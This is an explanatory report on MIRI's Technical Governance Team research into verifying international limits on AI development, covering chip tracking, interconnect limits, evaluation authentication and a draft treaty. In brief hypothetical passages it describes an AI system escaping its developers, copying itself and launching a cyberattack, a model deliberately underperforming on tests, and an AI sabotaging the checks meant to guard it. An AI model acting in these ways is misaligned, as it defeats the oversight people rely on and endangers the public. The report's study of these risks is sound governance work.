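# The MIRI Technical Governance Team on verifying international agreements about AI development

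## The question the team asked in 2024 and how it rated the answers

The Technical Governance Team is a research group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI systems smarter than people. For most of its history MIRI studied alignment, the technical problem of getting such systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. According to MIRI's job notice *Technical Governance Team Manager*, the institute turned towards communication and governance in summer 2023. Lisa Thiergart founded the team in February 2024. Much of its work concerns how rival states could check each other's compliance with any agreement they might make to limit AI development.

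*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the team's main answer. Aaron Scher, who had joined that July, did most of the writing and analysis, while Thiergart led the project and set its initial direction. The report gives their own views and not the institute's. The distinction matters because MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report repeats the institute's position that building powerful AI under current conditions "most likely kills everyone on Earth". The team's later research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favours an internationally coordinated halt. Scher and Thiergart mention a global pause as one possible aim of a treaty and leave the choice open.

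Scher and Thiergart define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party better grounds to believe another is keeping the rules, usually by detecting violations. This is a matter of degree, so even a weak tool counts, and readers who forget this can easily misread the ratings. The United Nations, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), defines verification as the ability of one party "to attest to the actions of another party", which sounds more like a pass or a fail.

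### Why the checks start from chips

Developers make a modern AI model through a training run, a very large calculation in which thousands of specialised processors adjust the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, until it performs well. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. The same AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, can generally do both training and inference, which causes much of the difficulty described below. "Compute" means these chips, or the amount of calculation they do. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training runs of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP.

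Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors can count chips, governments can withhold them, and few places make them. Scher and Thiergart put the number of plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. Model weights and training methods are harder to control, because anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model, and a better training method is only an idea. Looking for suspicious buildings would be much less reliable than tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could hide that. If developers can link several such clusters into one training run, a cheat would not need a conspicuous site.

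### The opponent and the politics

Scher and Thiergart consider a hard case in which the governments of the United States and China, with substantial distrust between them, each try to confirm that the other is honouring a bilateral agreement. The state is heavily involved in AI development, and any cheating is covert. The cheating country has physical possession of its own chips, billions of dollars to spend on AI and potentially billions more to spend on defeating the checks. Scher and Thiergart assume it is as skilled as the top category of attacker in a 2024 RAND Corporation study by Nevo and colleagues, which can have up to about a thousand people working for years on a single operation, with a budget of as much as $1 billion.

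A state with that much money and something to hide can afford inefficient training methods that a company would avoid, so a check that makes cheating 20 or 30 percent more expensive achieves very little. The team wants violations to cost several orders of magnitude more, and gives the example of a prohibited training run that takes over 100 times as long. At 100 times as long, a three-month run would take 25 years. The team adds that weaker measures can still be useful in combination.

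The team makes far more generous assumptions about politics. It assumes that the major powers are as determined to reach an agreement as the United States was to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide. Political will would not be enough by itself, because a country that cheats keeps the benefits of better AI while everyone shares the risk of catastrophe. The team illustrates its assumption with a few hypothetical scenarios. In one, an AI system escapes its developers, copies itself onto rented servers and launches a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. The United States and China would both like to stop, but each fears that the other will race on. In another, China threatens war over an American lead, and the inspections fall mostly on the United States, which holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. The team calls these scenarios plausible but does not present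 them as forecasts. It also concedes that a treaty might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if export controls and very strong security kept frontier AI inside the United States.

### Three goals chosen for convenience

Scher and Thiergart organise the field around three example goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that evaluations (tests of what a model can do) are authentic. The first two work together, because if inspectors can account for nearly all AI chips and show that those chips are doing something permitted, few are left for a secret project. Evaluations were included because scientists at an international meeting on AI safety in Venice had stressed them, and because European and American rules already referred to them.

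The team didn't think any of these was the best thing to ask for. A more ambitious treaty might require every frontier project to follow a safety case, meaning a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It might ban all dangerous activity in a data centre, including inference, or stop frontier development until people understand AI safety much better. But nobody could say in 2024 how to tell dangerous development from safe development, so the team used training size as a tractable proxy for danger, since a FLOP total is either above a threshold or below it.

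Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for danger over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Danger can also come from inference or from further training of an existing model, and a cap on pre-training limits neither. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge these problems but argue that the same verification mechanisms would serve other goals too. That is reasonable for tools that reveal what a chip is running, but much less so for tools that only distinguish large training runs from everything else.

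### What "High", "Medium" and "Low" mean

The appendix's tables of mechanisms have 114 rows in total, some of them repeats. Most rows give a feasibility rating and a time estimate. The scale is as follows.

- High: the authors know of no major technological hurdle. In their words, "the world basically knows how to do this", even if some details are fiddly.
- Medium: the mechanism needs some technological innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could likely manage in a year.
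- Low: the mechanism is particularly intractable politically, or is a very difficult technological project.

The time estimates cover both design and implementation. Most of the time goes to research and development, because the team assumes the political will exists. Putting many of these mechanisms in place would take thousands of people, and the team assumes this part is easy. It calls its assumptions "very optimistic", describes the estimates as preliminary and quick, and reports low confidence in most of them.

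A "High" rating means that a government could have the mechanism, not that the mechanism is hard to cheat. The clearest example is self-reported evaluations, in which a developer publishes its own test results and nobody checks them. Scher and Thiergart rate this High, at under a year, but note beside the rating that it provides "very little confidence on its own". Where they assess whether a mechanism would catch a determined state, they do so in the notes.

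The ratings also follow the scale's definitions only loosely. Those rated "Medium" include mathematically proven safety for AI systems, estimated at 3 to 15 years, and an agreement to train AI systems not to help break treaties, estimated at "1–100? years". Both are hard to reconcile with the definition's 200 experts and one year. Two ways of telling training from other work are rated "Low" with an estimate of under a year, apparently because they would fail, not because they would be hard to build. The ratings are best read as a rough sorting by people who knew the literature.

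### Access in place of technology

The team found that the vast majority of the mechanisms were not ready and needed years of research and development. It still concluded that verifying many international agreements was "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", because a state can let foreign inspectors in where a technical tool does not yet exist.

Earlier in 2024, Wasil and colleagues had already sorted ten verification methods by what each requires. A state can use some of them alone, such as satellite images. Inspections require the other state to let inspectors in, and automatic reporting by chips requires rules about hardware. Scher and Thiergart go further and treat access and technological maturity as substitutes, so that more of one can make up for less of the other.

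The team gives the example of showing that a data centre is not doing a large training run. Inspectors could read the code, which requires no significant research, although the team still rates this option Medium, at one to two years. But reading the code would expose the model's design and weights, which in some of the futures the team considers a government would guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Inspectors would also need a way to confirm that the code they are shown is the code running on the chips. To protect secrets in a related scheme with temporary access, the team suggests that inspectors could live on site, with restricted contact with home, until what they had learned was out of date, which might take months or a couple of years.

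The technical alternative is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG: a secure processor and tamper-proof casing that monitor or restrict an AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner declared and report only whether the two match. Opening the casing would destroy the chip. In principle, no foreigner would see the code. But someone still has to design the device, both sides have to confirm that it has no back door, and factories have to produce it in quantity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this will take two to five years, and they rate FlexHEG Medium, the same as reading the code. Their scale doesn't measure how much secret information a method exposes, so it cannot show the trade-off on which their optimism rests.

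That optimism holds up fairly well for counting chips, because an inspector with a list of serial numbers learns little about what the chips compute. Relying on access to check what they compute moves the burden from engineers to heads of government. The distrust that makes verification necessary also makes a state reluctant to show its code to a rival, and the optimism depends on assuming enough political will to overcome that reluctance. Scher writes in the abstract on the team's website that access can often replace technology "given sufficient political will from the relevant actors". "Likely feasible" therefore describes what governments could do if they were badly frightened. The engineering has not caught up quickly either. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) still found the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals "largely unexamined from an engineering perspective".

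### What cannot wait for a crisis

Scher and Thiergart think a national government that made verification a priority could have minimal versions of many mechanisms in months and more robust ones in a few years. But governments may not start until after a disaster, and the appendix lists six tasks that take years regardless of funding.

- FlexHEGs. Adding a secure processor and casing to existing chips would take one to three years. Building the protection into new chips would take two to five, including the time for them to become a large share of the world's stock.
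- A mutually trusted data centre, where a verifier could repeat samples of a state's declared computations without secrets leaking. Both sides would need confidence that no company in the supply chain, from NVIDIA to Micron, had planted a weakness in the hardware. This could mean years of joint work.
- Gathering and tracking the chips that already exist. The authors wanted closer monitoring of H100 resales during 2025, and incentives for small owners such as universities to house their chips in large data centres.
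- Concentrating and tracking the chip supply chain, so that no state can produce AI chips in secret.
- Inference-only chips, which could run models but would be useless in practice for training them. Development and testing would take at least two years, with mass production after that, and the authors allow that the task may be effectively impossible. MIRI notes that a market for inference chips has grown since 2024, but thinks a determined state might still manage to train on them.
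- Security for model weights. If weights never leave a few known buildings, inspectors know where to watch inference; once they leak, that chance may be gone. Protection against the most capable states could take many years. Thiergart has since founded a company to work on this, and MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile by a research training programme, gives 2028 as its target for data centres secure against nation-states.

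These lead times are hard to reconcile with the team's own expectations. MIRI reports that team members' views differ but that they share the belief that smarter-than-human AI has a significant chance of arriving before 2030.

### Whether the methods would survive highly capable AI

Scher and Thiergart designed for a human opponent, but they worry that states may agree to limits only once AI systems already match human experts at many tasks. By then, an operation that once took a thousand skilled people might have 100,000 AI workers at expert level or better, and many more organisations could mount a top-grade attack than the very few that could in 2024.

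Verification also relies on mechanisms built into chips, which take years to replace, while attackers using AI could find new ways around them much faster. Quantum computers or later technologies might break the cryptography behind several of the methods. A superintelligent system might find a new way to make advanced chips, so watching existing factories would no longer reveal who has them.

Defenders would have AI too, and the team accepts that this would help to some extent. Automated researchers could improve evaluations, and engineers could update some mechanisms as threats changed. But an AI system with aims of its own might sabotage the checks it was supposed to guard, so the benefit to defenders depends on solving the alignment problem that made a treaty attractive in the first place. The team bases its pessimism on an argument about speed and numbers, not on experiments, and qualifies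 it accordingly. It expects verification to be quite difficult against AI at the level of human experts, and thinks it is probably futile to design mechanisms in advance against superintelligence.

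## The November 2024 verdicts on what could be checked

### Locating the chips

Locating the chips is the easiest of the three goals against human opponents. In the low-tech version, each state declares its AI chips and the data centres that house them, and a central registry records every sale and move. Inspectors visit, check the identifiers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to confirm that nobody removes or swaps chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart rate the registry, the counting and the cameras High, with timelines of under a year each. Joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave is also rated High, with a timeline of under two years, and has a precedent in the START nuclear arms treaty.

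These ratings are believable for chips that a state declares, but undeclared chips are a harder problem. Millions of AI chips already existed in 2024, and as far as the team knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. New chips are easier to track because inspectors can work inside the factories (High, under a year). Documenting every handover along the supply chain is rated only Medium, at one to three years.

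A chip could instead report its own location. Servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is near. Replies to several servers give a rough position. The chip signs each reply with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware, so the servers know which chip answered. This method needs no inspectors and reveals only the chip's rough location. Scher and Thiergart rate it High, at two to four years.

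That rating looks generous. An attacker who extracts the key can use a computer in an approved building to answer for a chip elsewhere. In 2024 the team thought existing chips were likely insecure but could not be confident. MIRI wrote more bluntly in its 2026 summary that current security measures were not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. The method therefore depends on tamper-proofing, which Scher and Thiergart themselves rate Medium, at one to five years.

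Both versions track chips from the factory, and the team treats the search for secret data centres as a supplement. Satellites and power-grid analysis might find a site with more than 50,000 chips, but a violator could split 100,000 chips into 20 distant clusters of 5,000. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, any of which could power such a cluster. Most would be legitimate, since AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity that data centres used. Inspecting them all could also give foreign inspectors access to buildings that house a government's classified networks and contain no AI chips. Power use also becomes a weaker clue each year, because chips do about 1.6 times as much calculation per watt as the year before.

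### Showing that known chips are not training a large model

Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, so they are hard to tell apart by watching a chip. The crudest way to prove that chips aren't doing prohibited work is to unplug them. Scher and Thiergart rate this method High, at under a year. But it also stops permitted work, which the other methods try to let continue.

In partial re-running, the prover (the state whose chips are being inspected) declares what its chips did, and the verifier (the state doing the checking) has samples of that work repeated.

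1. The prover keeps a transcript of each training run. It contains the data, the settings, the starting point of the random-number generator, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model weights saved at intervals.
2. During the run, individual chips save snapshots of the weights in their memory, or short digital fingerprints of them.
3. A data centre that both sides trust loads a checkpoint, repeats a short stretch of training, and compares the result with the prover's records.
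4. The data centre tells the verifier only whether the two match.

This check takes far less compute than the original run and can confirm almost any property of it, including the model's design and training data. A prover could cheat in at least two ways. It could split one large run into many small ones, each starting from the weights where the last stopped. Requiring every declared run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce might prevent that. A prover could also invent a different transcript that fits the same snapshots, and Scher and Thiergart say this may be impossible to rule out.

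Scher and Thiergart rate partial re-running Medium, at one to five years. It needs a trusted data centre, which they also rate Medium but at one to six years, so the upper figure for re-running is probably too low. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues at Oxford also propose a jointly verified data centre, combined with special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary ones. They expect that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. This lends some support to the team's view, but it isn't fully independent, since Scher and Thiergart thank Harack for discussion or feedback on their project.

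FlexHEG, the secure processor and tamper-proof casing described above, would move the checking onto the chip. Besides comparing memory with declared work, the processor could count operations, or encrypt a chip's messages so that only approved chips can read them. It could also enforce a licence that lets the chip run for a fixed time or a fixed amount of calculation, then stops it until a regulator issues a new one. An international authority could change the rules later by remote update. If the casing resists tampering, inspectors would not need to know where the chip is.

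The team's estimate of two to five years fits the device better than the task of specifying which activity should trigger an alarm when a state is trying to disguise that activity. Even a ban on backpropagation, the step in training that works out how to correct each weight, would be hard to verify because the mathematics resembles that of permitted operations. Scher and Thiergart rate such a ban Low, at 2 to 15 years, and possibly impossible.

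Less intrusive methods monitor a chip from outside, through its power draw or network traffic, but they are easy to fool on their own. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity on average and inference uses 20 percent. A cheat who slows training to 20 percent to make it look like inference only doubles the length of the run, far less than the hundredfold delay the team wants.

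Their remedy is for inspectors to read the code once, while the chips do permitted work such as running a popular model, and record the power draw and traffic. A classifier learns to recognize that pattern. The verifier then monitors only power draw and traffic, and inspectors return to the code if the pattern changes or the prover introduces a new kind of work. The method protects some secrets because inspectors could watch the model run on harmless data. Its power draw is probably much the same whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity.

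Scher and Thiergart rate signatures High, at under two years. This is odd because signatures cannot begin without inspectors reading code, which they rate Medium. Earlier studies identified computing workloads from similar measurements, but nobody in those studies was trying to deceive the classifier. Medium seems the fairer rating until someone tests the method against a determined cheat.

In compute accounting, the prover adds the results together to show that, after subtracting all the work the verifier has confirmed, too little chip time remains for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s that each achieve 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. In 100 days it can do about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the prover has to account for a little over 70 percent of that. If separate sites can work on one model, their total unexplained compute has to stay below the cap, so a country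 with many data centres has to explain a much larger share.

Even honest records can understate the compute used, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10^25. A cheat could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use that compute for something else. Scher and Thiergart rate compute accounting Medium, at under a year, but the total is only as reliable as the methods used to obtain the figures.

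### Interconnect limits

An interconnect limit avoids that gap because it restricts what chips can do, so inspectors don't need a record of past use. They divide a data centre into pods, small groups of chips with fast links to each other, and cap how much data can pass between each pod and the outside. A pod can still answer text queries, but it exchanges data too slowly to join a large training run. Inspectors can confirm the wiring through cameras and visits, without reading any code. The team thinks this may be one of the most effective methods if states need verification soon.

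Scher and Thiergart work through an example with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights. Most of its pre-training used groups of 128 H100s, so they treat 128 chips as one pod. Each pod holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. At every step, each pod computes a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for each weight, and the pods average their gradients before the next step.

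- At 2 bytes per number, the gradient comes to about 810 gigabytes (GB), which each pod has to send and then receive back in averaged form.
- A pod processes 131,072 tokens (fragments of words) per step, at 6 operations per token for each weight. With 128 chips that each achieve 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, this takes 6.2 seconds.
- Sharing gradients therefore needs 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second in each direction.
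- For inference, Llama read about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, which scales up to 40,000 on 128. At 17 bits per token, enough to number a vocabulary of 128,000, the text needs about 85 kilobytes (KB) per second.

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Scher and Thiergart assume a cheat could use training methods that make data exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which would reduce the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest limiting bandwidth to 125 KB per second, or 1 megabit per second (Mb/s). This is about a hundredth of what training would need with those methods, and 1.5 times what text inference needs.

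At 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB per second, sending one full 810 GB gradient would take 6.48 million seconds, or 75 days. The pod now does this every 6.2 seconds. Scher and Thiergart give the same figure for loading the model into memory, since the weights take up as much space as the gradient. With the improved methods, an exchange shrinks to 8.1 GB and takes 18 hours, with about ten minutes of calculation between exchanges. Training would run roughly 100 times slower, and the 70 days they calculate for the original Llama run would become about 20 years.

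The 20-year estimate depends on the two assumed factors of 100, and the team calls this adjustment "a large source of error". If a cheater finds another tenfold saving in communication, the estimate falls to two years. The inference figure is also uncertain, because it is extrapolated from 16 chips to 128. Scher and Thiergart present the limit as a demonstration and say setting a real one would need information from AI developers.

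They also check a different way of dividing the work, in which each pod holds a few layers of the model and passes intermediate results to the next. This needs much less bandwidth, perhaps only 1,000 times as much as plain text. Even so, 128 pods under the limit would process 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with a generous allowance for compression, compared with 2.6 million in the original Llama run.

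Other problems come from outside the calculation:

- Nobody can wait 75 days to load a model. The team proposes a physical switch that opens a fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheat could exchange gradients through that opening too, although pods would have to train for about 28,000 steps in between, and the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500.
- A hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone would defeat the limit, so each pod may need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.
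- Images and video take up far more data than text, and a strict limit might prevent models from producing them.
- Developers may come to spend most of their compute on having models write training data. That is inference, and the limit permits it.
- A pod can still train by itself. At the speed assumed above, 128 H100s do about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, a sixth of a 10^25 FLOP run.
- A state that decides to leave the treaty only has to flip the switches.

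Scher and Thiergart's time estimate for interconnect limits depends on the version. Their general entry gives High, at under a year. Limits imposed through networking equipment, as in the example, also get High, but at one to two years. Limits built into new chips get Medium, at three to five years. One to two years is the more realistic figure for the example because somebody has to produce the switches and secure the pods against hidden links.

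### Testing the right model, and testing it well

If states want to evaluate each other's models, they need to know that the model under test is the one in use. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could show this. A TEE is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides its data from outsiders. During the test, it computes a fingerprint of the weights and code and signs it with the chip's private key. An inspector compares this with a fingerprint taken when the model is in use. The TEE also keeps the test questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the inspector.

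Scher and Thiergart consider this nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations and rate it Medium (one to four years), but the hardware is doubtful. In 2024 the protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 worked on only one chip at a time, and Llama 3.1 405B at full precision was too large for even eight. NVIDIA also had not designed the mode to withstand advanced physical attacks. A stolen private key would let a cheater forge the fingerprint, just as it would let them fake a chip's location.

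Developers also often modify a model between outside testing and release, which changes the fingerprint. A secure record of every change could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one (Medium, one to three years). In the meantime, inspectors could sit beside the developer's researchers during the tests (High, under a year), though this would put both sides' secrets at some risk. None of this would reveal a second, stronger model that a state keeps hidden. Spies and economic data might reveal one, but the team warns that two important uses of such a model, AI research and cyber operations, are hard to see from outside.

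Making the test informative is an unsolved scientific problem. Even an authenticated test could miss a dangerous ability, because evaluators may not find the prompts or extra training that bring out everything a model can do, and they may overlook whole categories of danger. A developer can also train a model to do badly on purpose, and a model might do so of its own accord. Scher and Thiergart rate proving that a test has brought out a model's full abilities as Medium (one to five years), but add that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI.

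In a March 2026 update, MIRI writes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and that evaluations might catch up if an international agreement slowed progress. That makes evaluations a poor basis for a first agreement, since they may become good enough only after another kind of limit is already working.

### Asking people

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart rate both High, with a timeline of under a year. A treaty could promise asylum to people who report violations and let inspectors interview AI researchers in neutral places. People can describe things that no chip measurement would show, such as whether a laboratory is keeping a vaguely worded safety promise. The team thinks these methods are likely to be critical if states need verification soon.

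The rating for whistleblowing assumes reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, which would be hard to set up within a year. A state can also restrict a secret project to a few loyal people. Whistleblowing is therefore more useful against projects that need hundreds of staff, and a lack of reports is weak evidence that a state is complying.

The ratings and times below are Scher and Thiergart's.

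| Mechanism | Rating | Time | Access required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry, chip counts and cameras | High | Under 1 year | Visits to data centres | Undeclared chips |
| Chips that report their location | High | 2–4 years | Remote contact with chips | Theft of the private key |
| Partial re-running | Medium | 1–5 years | Code, data and weights, inside a trusted data centre | No such data centre exists |
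| FlexHEG | Medium | 2–5 years | A device on every chip | Unbuilt hardware and no agreed test for violations |
| Power and network signatures | High | Under 2 years | Temporary access to code | Untested against deliberate deception |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year | Records of chip use | Gaps between declared and actual work |
| Interconnect limits | High | Under 1 year; 1–2 years with networking equipment | Visits and cameras, no code | Training methods that communicate less |
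| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years | Approved code in a TEE | Insecure chips |
| Proof that a test brings out full ability | Medium | 1–5 years | Possibly extra training of the model | May be impossible for advanced AI |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | High | Under 1 year | Private contact with staff | State pressure and small secret projects |

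## From limits on chips to limits on research, 2025 to mid-2026

In November 2025 the team used its findings to write a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt might last decades. The draft adopts two of Scher and Thiergart's three example goals, chip tracking and limits on training, and adds a ban on some kinds of research. Evaluations play a supporting role by helping officials decide whether the training limits need to change.

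### What the treaty would limit

The limits on training depend on total FLOP:

- Above 10^24, the draft bans training.
- Further training of an existing model, known as post-training, has a lower ceiling of 10^23.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must open its code and data to review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors check that it uses only methods on an approved list.
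- Below 10^22, anyone may train without permission.

The ceiling is below the training compute that leading developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a margin for error and for better training methods. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. Many of these models have public weights, so the draft lets people keep running them and tries only to prevent large changes to them.

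The treaty would require monitoring of any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Private owners could keep their chips, but within 120 days each government would have to place every such cluster in a declared facility and register it with the treaty's technical body. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. A violator who wanted to go faster would have to hide more chips or link small groups of them over slow connections. MIRI examined the second method in April 2026.

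### What inspectors could check at the start

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". The 2024 finding that most mechanisms needed years of research does not rule this out, because the draft starts with the simplest checks and requires operators to turn off any chips those checks cannot cover. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would stay at declared sites, and instruments would measure power draw and network traffic. Interconnect limits could keep the chips out of large training runs. If the technical body decides that these measures give too little assurance, operators must power the chips down, and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

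Scher and Thiergart had given chip counts, cameras and unplugging a rating of High and estimated under a year for each. Secure monitoring devices on the chips would come later. Scher and colleagues still allowed two to five years to develop them and knew of no significant progress since 2024.

The claim is therefore reasonable for declared chips, as long as governments accept that many of them may stand idle. It is weaker for military and intelligence data centres, which under one provision could admit fewer foreign inspectors and rely more on automated monitoring, which isn't ready yet. Until it is, the technical body would have to accept weak assurance or ask a rival state's armed forces to switch off their computers.

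For undeclared chips, the authorities would use sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews and informants. The draft's timetable starts with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should be monitoring all larger clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
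| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to break the ban, but a cluster just below a cut-off would have much more time than it needs. A site with 5,000 H100s might escape notice until day 10, by which time it could have done about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. That would not be a disaster by the paper's standard, since models of that size already exist. The timetable also allows two years for finding the smallest clusters, although the treaty's text requires governments to consolidate all of them within 120 days.

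A site that stays hidden is much more dangerous. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find clusters down to about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Scher and Thiergart had warned that a state could hide a site with 5,000. At the speed used in the table, that site would do about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, or 160 times the limit set by the ban. The treaty is "technically sufficient" only if sales records and informants reveal the sites that satellites miss.

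### Cheating members and outsiders

Within a week of publishing the draft, MIRI answered two objections to it. One was that a country would sign the treaty and then run a secret project. The team replied that such a project would need chips, skilled people and secrecy, and that the treaty would make each harder to get. Chip factories would work under observation, so new chips could not easily disappear. A member that suspected a site could request a challenge inspection and get access within 24 hours. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

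The team accepts that some chips would escape. One member guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would, and expects the number to fall as hidden chips wear out. If a state could gather them in one place, even the low end would make a site twice the size of the 5,000-chip one described above. The reply is stronger on what happens once a government has grounds for suspicion, but the draft has a gap here too. An Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would be suspicious, but neither could count on getting inspectors into a suspected site.

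The other objection is that countries outside the treaty would build superintelligence anyway. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Their answer relies on how few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. They would also have to stop their own citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research abroad. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, which would give other countries a reason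 to join.

This would slow a country that has few chips to begin with. But smugglers evade export controls, and by the draft's own estimate they have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. The draft also acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. It permits cyberattacks and military strikes on an illegal AI project as a last resort. A state may act on "credible evidence", and the Executive Council reviews the action, possibly only afterwards. If governments are prepared to bomb data centres, false alarms are as serious a problem as missed violations. The draft sets no acceptable rate for either.

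### Political will

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such a treaty did not exist in mid-2025, because neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They think this would change if leaders understood the danger. MIRI argues that support for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears, and suggests that a crisis, public pressure or better-informed policymakers could bring it about. Such shifts have happened before, but that doesn't establish how likely one is to happen in time.

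The draft also describes a gradual route to a treaty. The two countries would begin with a joint statement ruling out uses such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs. They would wait until the third stage to negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. An agreement on shared principles or a hotline would therefore be progress along this route, but would include no verification terms.

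### Why a cap on compute is not enough

AI improves through better algorithms and better data as well as through more compute. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, then in a little over four years a model trained with 10^22 FLOP will match one trained with 10^24 FLOP today, and developers could train it without telling anyone. A single discovery can also cause a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

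The rate might be much higher for models catching up to an ability that another model already has. In December 2025 the team published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, and at that rate the same hundredfold saving would take just over a year. A reader objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The objection is a good reason to doubt the figure as a measure of the best methods, but it matters less to a treaty inspector, who needs to know how little compute a cheat could use to copy an existing model.

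Limiting chips would also limit research if researchers needed many chips for their experiments. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 advances in pre-training behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute reported in the original papers. Researchers could have developed about half of the advances with no more than 8 H100s. A limit equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have allowed about half. The team estimates that researchers could have developed roughly two-thirds with fewer than 16 H100s, the treaty's limit.

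Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work confirming that ideas work in large models, so the research used more compute than the papers show. But researchers under a cap would learn to use less compute. The amount of hardware used for such work has been roughly doubling each year. If that continues, the median advance in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, and a cap below that might start to slow research.

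Counting advances also gives them all equal weight. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 91 percent of the efficiency gains, extrapolated to large 2025 models, to two advances whose benefits grow with scale. This suggests that a small secret laboratory would struggle to recognise or exploit the most important ideas. But one of the two advances was the switch to the transformer, whose inventors, by Barnett's figures, used hardware with less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. A cap on chips can therefore make such an idea hard to exploit without preventing its discovery.

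### Checking a ban on research

The draft treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and training spread across unmonitored sites. It lists only a few ways to check compliance, including interviews and resident auditors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) explores the problem in more depth. Scher uses the term "restricted research" only for work that would be banned, while the draft also uses it for work that officials would monitor.

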